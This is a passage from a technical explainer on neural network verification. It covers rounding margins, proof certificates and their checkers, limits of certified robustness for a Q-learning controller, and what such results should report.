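With outward rounding, the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the 100-million example, IBP then puts the sum between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the output between 0 and 8. This range contains the network's actual output of 0. For additions and multiplications, outward rounding in IBP also covers the network's own rounding if both calculations use the same precision and the same order of operations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and graphics processors often change the order.

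Backward substitution collects terms across layers, so outward rounding alone does not make its bounds sound. The two constants cancel, and the lower bound stays at 3. The designer must also subtract from Q_low a margin at least as large as the greatest difference between the deployed and exact outputs anywhere in the input set.

For a small controller, this margin is usually tiny. If a unit adds 64 products whose absolute values total 10, the standard formula bounds the rounding error at about 0.00004. Later layers can amplify that error, so the program must propagate the error bound through to the output. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit outputs at sampled states gives a useful estimate of the error, but doesn't guarantee a bound for the states in between.

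Murray's remedy adds a margin of this kind, with a proof that the proof assistant Rocq has checked. His method rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted, and took milliseconds per input. It certified nearly as many correct answers as before on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The Python program that carries out the check has no such proof.

Verifying the deployed code would avoid the gap between real and computed numbers, but current tools can't do this reliably. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11 percent of cases, a wrong one in 3 percent, and an inconclusive result in the rest.

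### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier finds a violation, it can supply the input that causes it, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a "proved" verdict normally comes with no evidence, even though verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code. The remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

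For a single lower bound, the proof can be very short. To show that Q(a1) is at least 0 in the worked network, the program supplies three inequalities:

- h1 ≤ 0.5·(s1 + s2) + 1
- h2 ≤ 0.5·(s1 − s2) + 1
- s1 ≤ 1

Adding the inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 3, so Q(a1) = 3 − h1 − h2 is at least 0. The checker only has to confirm that each inequality is valid and that the sum is right. If the program had used the wrong line, h1 ≤ 0.5·(s1 + s2), the checker would reject it.

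*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that does this arithmetic with exact fractions, so its result doesn't depend on a solver's numerical tolerance. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the problem. An agent that computes its bounds in one backward pass could therefore log a proof for each decision and have another program check the proofs after the run.

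Proofs from branch and bound are much longer, because every piece needs its own argument and the pieces must cover the whole input set. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker goes through the tree of splits and warns the user if a numerical error has invalidated any part of the proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports cutting the size of such proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average, and the checking time by 30 to 88 percent.

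The checker can have faults too, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker for Marabou's proofs in a language that let them prove it correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). Other researchers prove parts of the verifier itself correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) checks a method's bounding rules against all networks up to a chosen size at once, which would catch a rule that picks the wrong line. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) verifies the code that divides an input set into pieces, and uses random tests to compare the proved version with the Python program in use.

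A proof about real numbers still needs a margin for rounding error, and it must describe the network that is actually run. George and colleagues address the second requirement by using a single description of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, for both running and checking it. The proof does not cover their fast GPU code.

### How a correct certificate can mislead

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A classifier's certificate gives a distance from the input within which its answer won't change, but doesn't show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already pushed an input across a decision boundary, the wrong answer can receive a certificate.

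The same thing can happen with Q-values. Suppose the true state is s1 = 1, s2 = 0, and an attacker makes the sensors report s1 = −3, while the designer has set epsilon to 1. Both ReLUs are off throughout the box around the reported state, so the bounds are exactly 3 for a1 and 2 for a2. The agent takes a1 with a suboptimality certificate of 0. At the true state, a1 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 2. The calculation is correct, but the attack changed s1 by 4, which is four times the assumed limit.

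Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use certificates to learn where attacks can't succeed, which makes a successful one easier to find. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions. They also respond to the argument that these methods are still meant for specialists, saying that other people will rely on the results without knowing the limits.

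Part of the criticism applies less to CARRL because it doesn't need to detect an attack. Its bounds hold for the true state whenever the error is within epsilon, whether or not an attacker caused it. The warning about false confidence still applies to the choice of epsilon and to any description of the agent that omits epsilon.

### What to report

Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to give users enough information to judge a method for their own task, including its computing needs. For an agent that acts on certified bounds, a useful report would contain at least the following:

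| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Input set | Its shape, each epsilon in raw units, and the evidence for those limits |
| Network | The exact weights, preprocessing, number format and software version |
| Bounding method | The relaxation, any splitting, and the margin for rounding |
| Decisions certified | The share of all decisions, and what "certified" means |
| Gap to attacks | The average and largest difference between Q_low and the lowest Q-value found |
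| Run time | The average and slowest decision, and the hardware |
| Attack | The method, number of starts and steps, and the action rule it targets |

The share of certified decisions should be taken over all decisions, with those for which the calculation ran out of time counted as uncertified. Loose bounds can also lower this share, so it is easier to interpret alongside the results of an attack. For example, a designer might certify at 60 percent of steps that no error in the input set can change the agent's action. If an attack on the agent's actual rule changes the action at 10 percent of steps, then between 10 and 40 percent of steps are vulnerable. A weaker attack would lower the 10 percent figure without making the agent any safer.
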